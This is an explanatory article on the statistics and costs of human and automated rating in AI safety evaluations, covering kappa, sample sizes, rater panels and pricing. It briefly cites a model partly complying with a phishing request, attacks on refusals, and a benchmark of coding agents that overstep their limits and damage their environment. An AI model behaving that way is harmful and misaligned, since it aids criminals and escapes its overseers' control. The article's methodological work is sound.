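# Budgeting human evaluation in AI safety studies: sample sizes, pay, staffing and what automated scoring can replace

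## What do raters and automated scorers judge in a safety study?

AI safety studies measure how often a language model does something its developers or the public don't want, such as helping with a crime or giving reckless medical advice. Researchers send the model a set of requests and collect its responses. A response can be anything from a one-line refusal to the long transcript of an agent, which is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser. A rater (a person) or an automated scorer (software) then labels each response. One rater's judgement of one response is called a rating. Researchers calculate the study's reported percentage from these labels, so it can be no more accurate than they are.

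A model asked to write a phishing email aimed at a bank's staff might warn that phishing is illegal, decline to write the email, and then list the features that make such emails convincing. Raters and automated scorers have to judge whether that response complied with the request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated scorers based on 6,642 human labels, used a five-level scale on which the response could be rated 2 or 3. Level 2, "indirect refusal", covers a model that seems to engage but redirects or leaves the information incomplete. Level 3, "partial compliance", covers some relevant information with significant caveats. The audit counted level 3 and above as harmful, so whether the attack counted as successful would depend on which of the two levels the rater chose.

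Suppose a study collects 200 responses from one model, of which 20 comply outright and 30 look like the phishing reply. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful response, is 10% if raters put all 30 at level 2 and 25% if they put them at level 3.

### From exact answers to the quality of reasoning

Some labels require almost no judgement at the scoring stage. A program can compare the model's answer to a multiple-choice question with the correct letter, and unit tests can run the model's code and check what it does. The human judgement happens earlier, when somebody writes the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, a competent agent can fail because the instructions were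 incomplete.

Whether a response refuses is also a yes-or-no question, but a looser one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models turn requests down, separates it from what reason the model gave and whether the refusal was explicit or implicit. Clear refusals and clear compliance are easy to label, but replies like the phishing one are neither, so many studies grade the degree of compliance on a scale and then choose a cut-off.

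Degree of compliance still differs from harm. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply and ignored whether the content would work, so malicious code that does not run could still count as harmful. That rule suits a study of whether a model's safeguards hold, but not a study of whether the model gives criminals real help. The same paper cites earlier work in which a large fraction of supposed successes turned out to be invented or practically useless instructions.

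Judging usefulness takes knowledge of the subject. The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) used two biology benchmarks that show what this involves. For one, doctoral-level biologists wrote the scoring guides, which cover conceptual accuracy, experimental design and clarity of explanation. The other gives an agent 0 to 6 points for how well it orders DNA through a supplier's programming interface. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) sets out a method for judging how much a model helps a scientist, because most evaluations consisted of short questions and could not measure this.

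Quality of reasoning is the least mechanical thing to judge. The rater reads the reasoning trace (the steps a model writes before its answer) or the argument in the answer itself, and decides whether each step follows and whether the conclusion claims more than the steps support. A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, since bad steps can reach it by luck. For a test of this kind in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the latter half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations, then asked whether the model noticed that it lacked information or answered confidently anyway, a question with no answer key.

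Evaluators are constantly tempted to move back up this list. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that the decision to automate scoring pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a team that wanted to measure usefulness can end up counting refusals instead.

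### What goes into a scorer and what comes out

The simplest scorer is a text match, which compares the response with a target word, number or pattern and marks it "correct" or "incorrect". *Standard Scorers*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes variants that look for the target anywhere in the response, look for it only at the end, or require the whole response to equal it. The software counts each incorrect response as 0 when it computes accuracy. It also treats an empty response as incorrect, which suits factual quizzes better than studies of refusals. To detect refusals, researchers can search for stock phrases such as "I cannot help". The phishing reply contains one, so a text match would probably count it as a refusal and miss the list of features that follows. Unit tests are similar because they also apply a fixed rule.

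A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort responses into categories. It usually takes in the request and the response, and returns a category or a score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used one called StrongREJECT to select responses for its raters. StrongREJECT scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated anything above 0.5 as harmful. The attack success rate therefore depends partly on the choice of threshold.

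An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model given a prompt with scoring instructions. In the single-prompt version that Dev and colleagues tested, the instruction and a scale describing every possible score stay fixed, while the question and response change each time. The judge outputs text, so a program has to extract the grade. The default prompt in AISI's software instructs the judge to write "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and a text match extracts the letter.

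The literature often calls trained classifiers LLM judges too, since many of them are language models with extra training, but the difference affects a study's budget. A team needs new labelled examples to change what a classifier measures, but only a new prompt to change what an LLM judge measures. Either change requires a new check against human ratings. Providers of LLM judges may also block the material used in safety studies. Afrasyab could not use GPT-5.5 to grade the original medical conversations because OpenAI's input filter rejected every call, and xAI's filter blocked Grok on 2 of 200 items in another part of the study.

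### Who serves as a rater

Crowd raters have no special training, and studies typically hire them through a labelling company. *A Coin Flip for Safety* obtained 4,272 of its labels through Labelbox, whose workers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples with known labels. The researchers then reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-benign decisions. Trained generalists have practised with the rubric and discussed hard cases, but they know no more biology or medicine than most people. Expert raters have professional knowledge, but they cost more and are harder to find.

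Very often, though, the raters are the authors. They labelled the other 2,370 responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, two authors independently coded 100 pairs of requests and responses and agreed perfectly on whether the model had complied. Authors know the rubric better than anyone, so they can agree more easily, and their agreement tells us less about how a stranger would apply the same rubric. They also know which result they are hoping for. Hiding the model's name and the scorer's verdict from the raters helps reduce this bias, and *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of attacks on models' refusals, hid both.

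By convention, a study that tests an automated scorer treats its raters' judgement as correct, whoever the raters are. That judgement is called the reference label. But Dev and colleagues caution that human graders make errors too. In Afrasyab's study, two independent clinicians read the same 50 answers against the same criterion, and one found 52% of them appropriate while the other found 70%. Raters don't always agree with themselves either. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), people who met the same question twice gave the same score 82% of the time.

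Part of the remedy is to write down what counts as a good answer. AISI's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI* recommends revising the question and its answer guidance together over several rounds, and Anthropic treats a task as ready only if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Raters can also discuss the responses they disagree on and settle on one reference label for each, as they did in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. A single label hides the original disagreement, so a study should also report how large it was before the discussion.

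### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters label the same 100 responses. Both call 85 of them refusals, both call 5 compliances, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater calling five of those refusals. They agree on 90% of the responses, but two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 82% on average. Each rater called 90 responses refusals, so two random raters would both say "refusal" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of responses and both say "compliance" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

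Cohen's kappa takes this chance agreement out. With P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

The raters' agreement is 44% of the way from chance to perfect. This low figure reflects real disagreement, since at least one rater saw compliance in 15 responses but both saw it in only 5. Yet each rater would report a compliance rate of exactly 10%, so matching rates are no evidence that two raters agree about individual responses.

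If the labels had been evenly balanced, with 45 shared refusals, 45 shared compliances and the same 10 splits, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.80. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, raters agreed on 89.0% of their compliance labels, with a kappa of 0.80. They agreed on 85.2% of their coherence labels, but kappa was only 0.24 because nearly every response was coherent. Kappa can also be negative. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, one LLM judge had a kappa of 0.85 against human labels on file reading and −0.01 on damage to the computing environment, which rarely occurred. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the label counts.

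Scales with more than two levels also need weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two ratings are close. Plain kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as no closer than ratings of 1 and 5.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the right label

Kappa treats both raters alike. When one is the reference and the other is a scorer being tested, it helps to count false positives and false negatives separately. A response is positive if it shows the behaviour the study is counting. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive responses that the scorer labels positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative responses that it labels negative. The table compares GPT-5.5, acting as an LLM judge, with the stricter of Afrasyab's two clinicians. A positive here is an overconfident answer, and the counts are calculated from the rates and error counts in the paper.

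| | Clinician: overconfident | Clinician: appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: overconfident** | 7 | 1 |
| **Judge: appropriate** | 17 | 25 |

The judge flagged 7 of the 24 answers that the clinician rated overconfident, a sensitivity of 29%, and passed 25 of the other 26, a specificity of 96%. It would have reported an overconfidence rate of 16%, compared with the clinician's 48%. The raw agreement of 64% doesn't show which kind of error was more common. A team that knows both sensitivity and specificity can partly correct the headline rate, but these figures depend on whose labels serve as the reference. Against the more lenient clinician's labels, the same verdicts have a sensitivity of 40% (6 out of 15) and a specificity of 94%.

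A scorer is consistent if it gives the same answer the same label each time, and valid if the label is right. A text match is perfectly consistent but will mislabel the phishing reply every time. Agreement among several judges doesn't show that a label is right either. All four of Afrasyab's LLM judges called 31 of the 50 answers appropriate, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those.

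Agreement with people is better evidence because people supply the reference. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable model behaviour, the LLM judge agreed with human raters almost as well as they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.71 versus 0.76), so on that rubric it was nearly interchangeable with one more rater. But Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that high agreement does not establish that the judge and the people are rating the same thing.

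In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of psychologically informed refusals, the LLM judge and the human raters may have been judging different things. On a five-point scale, the judge scored the psychological grounding of responses 0.56 points higher than one rater did and 0.94 points higher than the other. The researchers suspect that the raters compared each response with psychological theory in general, while the judge assessed only whether it was reasonable given what the user had said. If so, running the judge again would reproduce the gap, and the rubric needs to specify which standard to apply.

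## How many responses need rating, and by how many people each?

An attack success rate or a mean score is subject to chance because researchers collect only some of the responses a model could give and hire only some of the people who could judge them. Collecting more responses reduces both sources of error, while collecting more ratings of the same responses reduces only the error from the choice of raters. The easiest approach is to calculate the number of responses first, as if every label were correct, and then allow for disagreement between raters.

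### The margin of error for one rate

Suppose a model complies with a share p of harmful requests, and a team labels its responses to n different requests. The observed compliance rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. About 95% of such samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, and that distance is the margin of error, E:

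E = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E²

For a rate of 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.8416 × 0.25/0.0025, which rounds up to 385 responses. Teams that can't guess the rate in advance usually plan for 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest there and the sample is big enough whatever the true rate is. Halving the margin takes four times as many responses (1,537 for plus or minus 2.5 points).

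Estimating a rate near 10% with the same 5-point margin takes only 139 responses, but an interval from 5% to 15% is of little use for deciding whether a safeguard works. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes 865 responses.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the averages of large samples follow a bell curve. With few responses and few positives, it can give impossible values. If 2 of 50 responses comply, the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that works better for small samples, runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the bell-curve method with fewer than a few hundred data points. Studies with expert raters can easily be that small. In Afrasyab's study, for example, clinicians read 50 answers.

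### Telling two models apart

Comparing two models takes more responses, because both rates are uncertain. The usual plan fixes two probabilities. The test should report a difference only 5% of the time when none exists, and it should detect a real difference of a given size 80% of the time. The 80% is the study's power. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of responses per model is approximately

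n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 15% rate takes 683 responses per model, or 1,366 for both, since n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025. The size of the gap affects n far more than anything else in the formula.

| True rates | Responses per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 197 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,531 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 |
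| 10% and 12% | 3,839 |

A team that rates 200 responses per model has about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference between unsafe-response rates of 10% and 15%. If it finds no difference, it has learned little, but readers may take this as evidence that the models are equally safe. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined large datasets of human preferences between models' outputs and found that most comparisons had small margins, which take far more judgements to detect than researchers usually collect. Lee concludes that inconclusive human evaluations often reflect too little data rather than equivalent models.

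Comparing two models takes fewer prompts if both receive the same ones and their results are compared prompt by prompt. Nearly every model complies with some requests and almost none complies with others, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced many evaluators to the method. In the formula, pairing subtracts 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) from the square bracket, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. If ρ is 0.5 (an assumption), telling 10% from 15% takes 347 prompts instead of 683 per model. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates these sample sizes, and its simulation mode lets users set how much of the two models' results comes from shared difficulty.

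Researchers can also average over repeated answers to each prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which a model that solves half of 164 coding problems has a standard error of 4 points. Combining pairing with averaging reduces the standard error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points. Unit tests can check the repeated answers at almost no cost, but without them people would have to rate each one.

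Studies that compare many models need a stricter significance threshold, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Five models make ten pairs, so Holm's correction, one of the two that *evalci* offers, starts by testing the most significant pair at 0.05/10 instead of 0.05. To detect a difference between rates of 10% and 15% at that threshold with 80% power, a team needs 1,159 responses per model.

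### Behaviours that never appear

Some of the most serious behaviours are so rare that raters find no examples. The margin-of-error formula then gives plus or minus zero, which can't be right. A better approach is to work out how high the true rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of a clean sample. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent responses are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

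p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean responses, a team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean responses. A single positive raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 responses.

The bound applies only to requests like the ones in the sample. A model that refuses 300 plainly worded requests may still comply when an attacker disguises them. The rule also assumes that the rater catches every case of the behaviour. If the rater catches only a fraction s of cases (the sensitivity), the bound becomes 3/(n × s). Afrasyab's LLM judge had a sensitivity of 29%, so finding no cases in 300 responses would only show that the rate is below about 3.4%.

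### Repeated responses to the same prompt

All these formulas assume independent responses. Safety studies often break the assumption by sampling each prompt several times or by testing paraphrases of one request. If a model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse it again, so the second response adds less information than a response to a new request.

The design effect measures the loss. If a study collects m responses per prompt, and two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of r, the variance of the overall rate is larger than it would be with independent responses by a factor of

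1 + (m − 1)r

With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 270 independent ones. At a rate of 50%, the margin of error is 6.0 points, compared with the 3.1 points given by the simple formula. Sampling more responses from the same 100 prompts would help little, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 100/0.3, or about 333, independent responses.

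Ignoring the design effect in this example makes the standard error 48% too small. Errors of that size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, though clustering may not be the only cause. *A Calibrated Instrument* avoids the problem by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when estimating uncertainty.

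If new prompts cost nothing, one response per prompt is always best. But good prompts can be expensive, for instance when a biologist has to write them. If a prompt costs c_P and rating a response costs c_R, the best number of responses per prompt is

m = √[(c_P/c_R) × (1 − r)/r]

If a prompt costs five times as much as a rating and r is 0.3, the best number of raters per response is 3.4. The cost ratio and r are both assumptions, but the result is fairly insensitive to them because the formula takes a square root.

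### One rating each, or several?

Raters disagree, so the next decision is how many of them should see each response. Suppose they use a five-point scale. A rating then has three parts: the overall mean, the amount by which this response is better or worse than the mean, and the amount by which this rater departs from what raters in general would give the response. The second part has a variance of σ²_I, the item variance, and the third has a variance of σ²_R, the rater variance. With N responses and K ratings of each, the variance of the mean score is

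σ²_I/N + σ²_R/(NK)

The total number of ratings is NK. If a team can afford 600, the second term stays the same however the team divides them. The first term depends only on the number of responses, N, so it grows as K rises and N falls. For estimating an average, 600 responses with one rating each are therefore better than 200 with three.

The answer can change when responses are expensive to produce. Let each response cost c_I and each rating c_R, so that the budget is B = N(c_I + K × c_R). Substituting for N turns the variance into

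(σ²_I + σ²_R/K)(c_I + K × c_R)/B

When this is multiplied out, one term grows with K (σ²_I × c_R × K) and another shrinks (σ²_R × c_I/K). The variance is lowest when the two are equal:

K = √[(σ²_R × c_I)/(σ²_I × c_R)]

A chatbot's reply costs a fraction of a cent, so the formula gives a K close to zero and one rating per reply is best. Long agent runs cost more and can justify more ratings. If a run costs $40, a rating costs $10 and the rater variance is 1.5 times the item variance, the best K is 2.4. Two or three ratings do equally well, with 16% less variance than one for the same budget. If the run costs $4 instead, K falls to 0.8 and one rating is best.

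### When each response needs a reliable score

Some studies need a reliable label for each response, not just an average across responses. A team testing an automated scorer needs labels to compare its scores against, and a team studying which requests break a safeguard needs to know which responses were harmful. One rater's opinion may be too unreliable for either purpose.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between responses. For one rater it is ρ₁ = σ²_I/(σ²_I + σ²_R). Averaging K ratings divides the rater variance by K, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

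ρ_K = K × ρ₁/(1 + (K − 1)ρ₁)

The number of raters needed for a target reliability ρ_K is K = ρ_K(1 − ρ₁)/[ρ₁(1 − ρ_K)], where ρ₁ is the reliability of a single rater. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.4 and the target is 0.8, K = 0.8 × 0.6/(0.4 × 0.2) = 6. A target of 0.9 takes 14 raters. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2, even a target of 0.8 takes 16. On yes-or-no labels, Cohen's kappa is close to the single-rater reliability if the raters use each label about equally often. The human raters in *EUDAIMONIA* had a kappa of 0.76, so two raters would be enough to exceed 0.8.

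The table divides 600 ratings in five ways, for a single-rater reliability of 0.4 and ratings with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Ratings per response | Responses | Margin of error on the mean | Reliability of each response's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | ±0.08 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 300 | ±0.09 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 200 | ±0.11 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 100 | ±0.14 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 50 | ±0.19 | 0.89 |

A fixed budget can give a precise average across responses or precise scores for individual responses, but not both. The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If the rubric misleads all six raters in the same way, their average score will be wrong despite being reliable.

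With yes-or-no labels, mistakes also don't always cancel out. Suppose 10% of responses are truly harmful, and each rater mislabels 20% of both the harmful and the harmless ones. With one rating per response, the measured harmful rate will average 26%, because there are nine times as many harmless responses to mislabel. A majority vote of three raters lowers it to 18%, and a vote of five to 15%. Collecting more responses with one rating each would make the estimate more precise but leave it centered on 26%. One rating per response is therefore best when the target is the average rating or when a team can correct for known error rates, but several are better when positives are rare and have a definite right answer that raters often miss.

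### Why some researchers want more than ten raters

Advice from Google Research seems to contradict the case for single ratings. In a March blog post, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) wrote that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of human opinion often takes more than ten. They also wrote that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers divide them well.

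The post describes simulations from *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The "forest" is many items with few raters each, and the "tree" is few items with many raters each. The researchers generated labels for a panel of people and for two models. Model A imitated the people perfectly by drawing its labels from the same distribution, while Model B drew from that distribution mixed with noise. A good evaluation should find that A is better, and the researchers looked for the fewest ratings that gave a statistically significant result. They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 labels per item, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

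The simulated labels come from distributions fitted to existing datasets, to keep them realistic. The dataset most relevant to safety is DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), in which, unusually, all 123 raters judged every one of the 350 chatbot conversations. The table gives the results for DICES with 30% noise in model B. The third column shows which number of raters gave the lowest p-value (the strongest evidence that the models differ), and the last shows which number gave the narrowest confidence interval on the same budget.

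| How the study scores a model | Smallest sufficient budget | Raters per item, lowest p-value | Raters per item, narrowest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority vote | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 500 | 80 | 7 |
| Wins | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |

Total variation and KL divergence measure how far a model's distribution of labels is from the human distribution. "Wins" counts the items on which one model's distribution is closer to the human one than the other model's is.

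The numbers are large because the spread of opinion has to be estimated separately for each item, and a few raters aren't enough to do that. Suppose people split evenly on whether a response is harmful. Five raters estimate that 50% with a standard error of 22 points, so they could easily split four to one. Twenty-five raters bring the standard error down to 10 points, and it takes 100 to reach 5. With one human label and one model label per item, a model that matched the human spread would still disagree with the human half the time on such an item. Better and worse models then look much alike, however many items the study includes.

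With majority-vote accuracy, by contrast, each item's majority label for both models settles on the most common answer as the number of labels per item grows. The noise in model B, the worse model, therefore disappears from its majority labels, and its accuracy catches up with the better model's. The study also has fewer items on which to compare the two.

The last column of the table makes the advice less clear-cut than the blog post suggests. For total variation, the lowest p-value came from 80 raters per item, which limits a budget of 500 ratings to about six conversations. The narrowest interval came from seven raters per item and about 71 conversations. Six conversations might be enough to distinguish two simulated models whose items all come from one distribution, but a safety team should not expect them to represent everything its users ask. A team that wants to report the size of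 a difference, not only whether one exists, has good reason to prefer the smaller panel. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the results with newly collected ratings, because their laboratory could not afford it.

The figure of 1,000 ratings also needs care, because it depends on a fairly large gap between the models. An earlier study from the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), simulated numerical ratings with smaller differences. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, to get a significant result on mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's scores and the human ones.

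They also found that when models are compared by the number of items they win, adding items helps more than adding raters. They explain that a win depends only on which model has the lower error. If model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12, A wins the item. If a new set of raters changes A's error to 0.11, A still wins, so more raters would have made no difference. Mean absolute error changes with every small movement in the scores, so it benefits more from the steadier scores that extra raters provide.

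### Raters with habits

*Forest vs Tree* treated each rating as coming from a new person. In practice, the same people rate many responses, and some are consistently stricter than others. In the May 2026 follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues resampled real ratings while keeping each rater's habits. With DICES, they drew a set of conversations and a set of raters, and every chosen rater judged every chosen conversation. They compared this with a version that drew raters separately for each conversation, which did not preserve differences in strictness between raters.

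Keeping the habits raised the best number of raters per conversation from 40 to 100 when the measure was mean absolute error or the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares spreads of opinion. For majority-vote accuracy, the best number stayed at 40. The researchers tried no panel larger than 100, so the best number for the first two measures may be higher.

The results also complicate the rule that majority-vote accuracy needs more items, not more raters. *Forest vs Tree* found one rater per conversation best for accuracy on DICES, with 1,000 ratings. The follow-up needed 5,000 ratings and 40 raters per conversation, even in the version without habits. The two studies generated their labels and weakened model B in different ways, and the follow-up doesn't isolate which change mattered. On a dataset of toxic social media comments, one rater per comment remained best for accuracy, but the researchers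 had only about five real ratings of each comment to resample. The small pool may partly explain this result, because cutting DICES to five raters produced similar results.

Smaller differences between the models again required many more ratings. With habits included and the noise in model B reduced from 30% to 20%, the number of ratings needed for mean absolute error on DICES rose from 1,000 to 2,500. For majority-vote accuracy, even 50,000 ratings were not enough.

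Habits require another term in the variance of a mean score. If R different raters share the work equally, and the variance between their personal averages is σ²_H, the variance becomes

σ²_I/N + σ²_H/R + σ²_E/(NK)

where σ²_E is the rater variance that remains once the habits have a term of their own. The middle term doesn't shrink as the team adds responses. Assume that raters' personal compliance rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is modest next to the 18-point gap between Afrasyab's two clinicians. A study of 385 responses with two raters would then have a margin of error of about 8.5 points, not 5. With ten raters it would be 5.9.

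In the DICES simulation, every rater judged every conversation, so adding raters per conversation also added raters to the study. That probably explains some of the rise from 40 to 100. A team that only wants an average can get the same benefit without extra ratings by dividing the work among more people. For instance, 50 raters could each judge a different set of 20 responses, giving 1,000 responses with one rating each.

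### Evidence for spreading ratings out

Before *Forest vs Tree*, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) tested whether machine translation studies should rate more items or use more raters per item. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments from professional translators, with three raters for every document. They drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many repeats of the same study, and checked whether significant differences between systems in one repeat went in the same direction in the next. Rankings were consistently more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice.

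Rankings were also much more stable when the same rater judged every system's translation of a document than when raters were assigned without restriction. For English-German, the stability roughly doubled. A strict rater then lowers every system's score alike, which doesn't affect the comparison. Safety teams can do the same by giving one rater all the models' responses to a prompt, with the models' names hidden. Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, although their two language pairs gave opposite results on this. They warn that their findings might not carry over from trained translators to other kinds of rater.

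*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with emotion labels, using recorded dialogues in which three people had labelled each utterance. One test predicted a rater's label from the labels that other raters had given the same utterance. The second of these labels improved the prediction only 32 to 38% as much as the first, depending on the dataset. Another test compared spreading a fixed budget of labels evenly over the utterances with giving three labels to some and none to the rest. Even spreading did better in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and the difference was significant in 14.

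This second test involved predicting the labels of the next utterance in the dialogue and used panels of at most three people, so it can't show whether ten or a hundred raters would reveal something that three do not. It does support having all the material rated once before paying for repeat ratings.

Much of the conflict between these results arises because the studies estimated different things. Riley and colleagues ranked translation systems by their average scores, and by the variance formula, single ratings are better for estimating averages. The studies that favour large panels mostly measured how closely a model reproduces the spread of human opinion. A typical safety study reports an average, such as the share of responses that comply, so single ratings suit it too. A large panel is necessary for testing whether a model's judgements of offensive content match the public's.

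Ranking systems also takes less data than scoring them precisely. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of speech synthesis in Indian languages, rankings of five systems became stable with about 200 raters, and rankings of seven with about 100. The confidence intervals around the scores were still wide, so small differences between neighbouring systems were unreliable.

### Estimating the variances from a pilot

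A team rarely knows its item and rater variances in advance, but it can get rough estimates from a small pilot. Suppose three people each rate the same 50 responses. The team calculates the variance of the three ratings for each response, and the average of these 50 variances estimates the rater variance. It then calculates the variance of the 50 mean scores, which still includes a third of the rater variance, and subtracts that third to estimate the item variance. If the rater variance and the variance of the mean scores are both 0.6, the item variance is 0.6 − 0.6/3 = 0.4 and the single-rater reliability is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4, as in the table of 600 ratings.

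The main study should still include some repeat ratings, because the team can't measure disagreement between raters from single ratings alone. With 600 ratings, the team could have one person rate each of 500 responses, then send a random 50 of those to two more people. The margin of error on the mean, using only the first rating of each response, rises from 0.080 to 0.088 points, but the team can report how well its raters agreed on the study's own responses.

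## How long does human rating take, and what does it cost per hour?

The cost of a rating is the time it takes multiplied by the rater's hourly rate, plus any fee to the platform that supplied the rater. At five minutes each, 600 ratings take 50 hours. That would cost about $800 with crowd raters at $16 an hour including fees, or $5,000 with scientists at $100 an hour. The scientists' rate is about six times the crowd raters' rate, but the time per response varies far more between tasks, from under half a minute to over half an hour, so a team that runs a pilot should time its raters.

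### People and software grading the same responses

Dev and colleagues recorded the time and cost of human grading when they tested LLM judges. They recruited six people without relevant expertise from a large research institution, had them grade responses that experts had already graded, and compared their grading with GPT-4.1's.

Three administrative assistants each spent about five hours grading 47 student essays on a scale of 1 to 6, or 6.4 minutes an essay. Three research assistants, who had taken at most introductory biology at college, each spent about four hours grading the same 48 answers to biology questions, or five minutes an answer. The biology rubric listed between 1 and 22 items per question, and the raters marked each item as present or absent.

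These times partly reflect what the researchers asked for. They told the essay graders to finish in roughly three to five hours and the biology graders in four to six. One group finished at the top of its range and the other at the bottom.

The institution's rate was $60 an hour including overhead, so the raters were paid less than that. At a dollar a minute, an essay cost $6.38 to grade and a biology answer $5.00. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for $0.19 and all 48 biology answers in 16 seconds for $0.16, less than half a cent per response in both cases. On these figures, human grading cost at least 1,500 times as much per response.

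Few teams pay $60 an hour for untrained raters, so Dev and colleagues repeated the calculation with rates from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit study participants. Prolific recommended $12 an hour and charged academics a 33.3% fee, or about $16 an hour in total. If Prolific's workers were equally fast, the biology answers would cost $63.98 and the essays $79.90. The report gives savings of 400 times for biology and 726 times for essays. The biology figure is right, but the essay figure should be about 420, which is $79.90 divided by the $0.19 cost of the GPT-4.1 run.

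The table shows how far, on average, each grader's scores were from the experts'. The errors are rescaled so that benchmarks with different scoring scales can be compared. On the essay scale, an error of 13% is about 0.7 points.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | Non-expert people | Automated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays (PERSUADE) | 13.4% | 15.9% | 28.6% |
| Biology answers (BioTAQ) | 12.0% | 18.7% | not tested |
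| Responses to harmful requests (HarmBench) | 9.8% | not tested | 34.6% |
| Agents ordering DNA (TwistDNA) | 3.8% | not tested | 12.9% |

The baselines were Prometheus, a family of open models further trained as graders, and for the DNA task GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4.1. HarmBench is the closest of the four to a typical safety study. Three people had labelled each of its responses yes or no, and Dev and colleagues summed the labels into a score from 0 to 3. Dev and colleagues did not hire non-experts for HarmBench, so the cost comparison doesn't cover the kind of judgement that safety teams most often need.

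GPT-4.1's figures in the table come from a single prompt containing the experts' rubric. Dev and colleagues also tried four more elaborate methods: having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, scoring each item on a list in a separate call, splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and using a program called DSPy to tune the prompt on synthetic examples. On HarmBench, the rewritten rubric raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 43.6%, and DSPy raised it to 46.9%. Scoring items separately helped a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. For the larger models, though, the cheapest method was usually also the most accurate.

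### How far the comparison can be trusted

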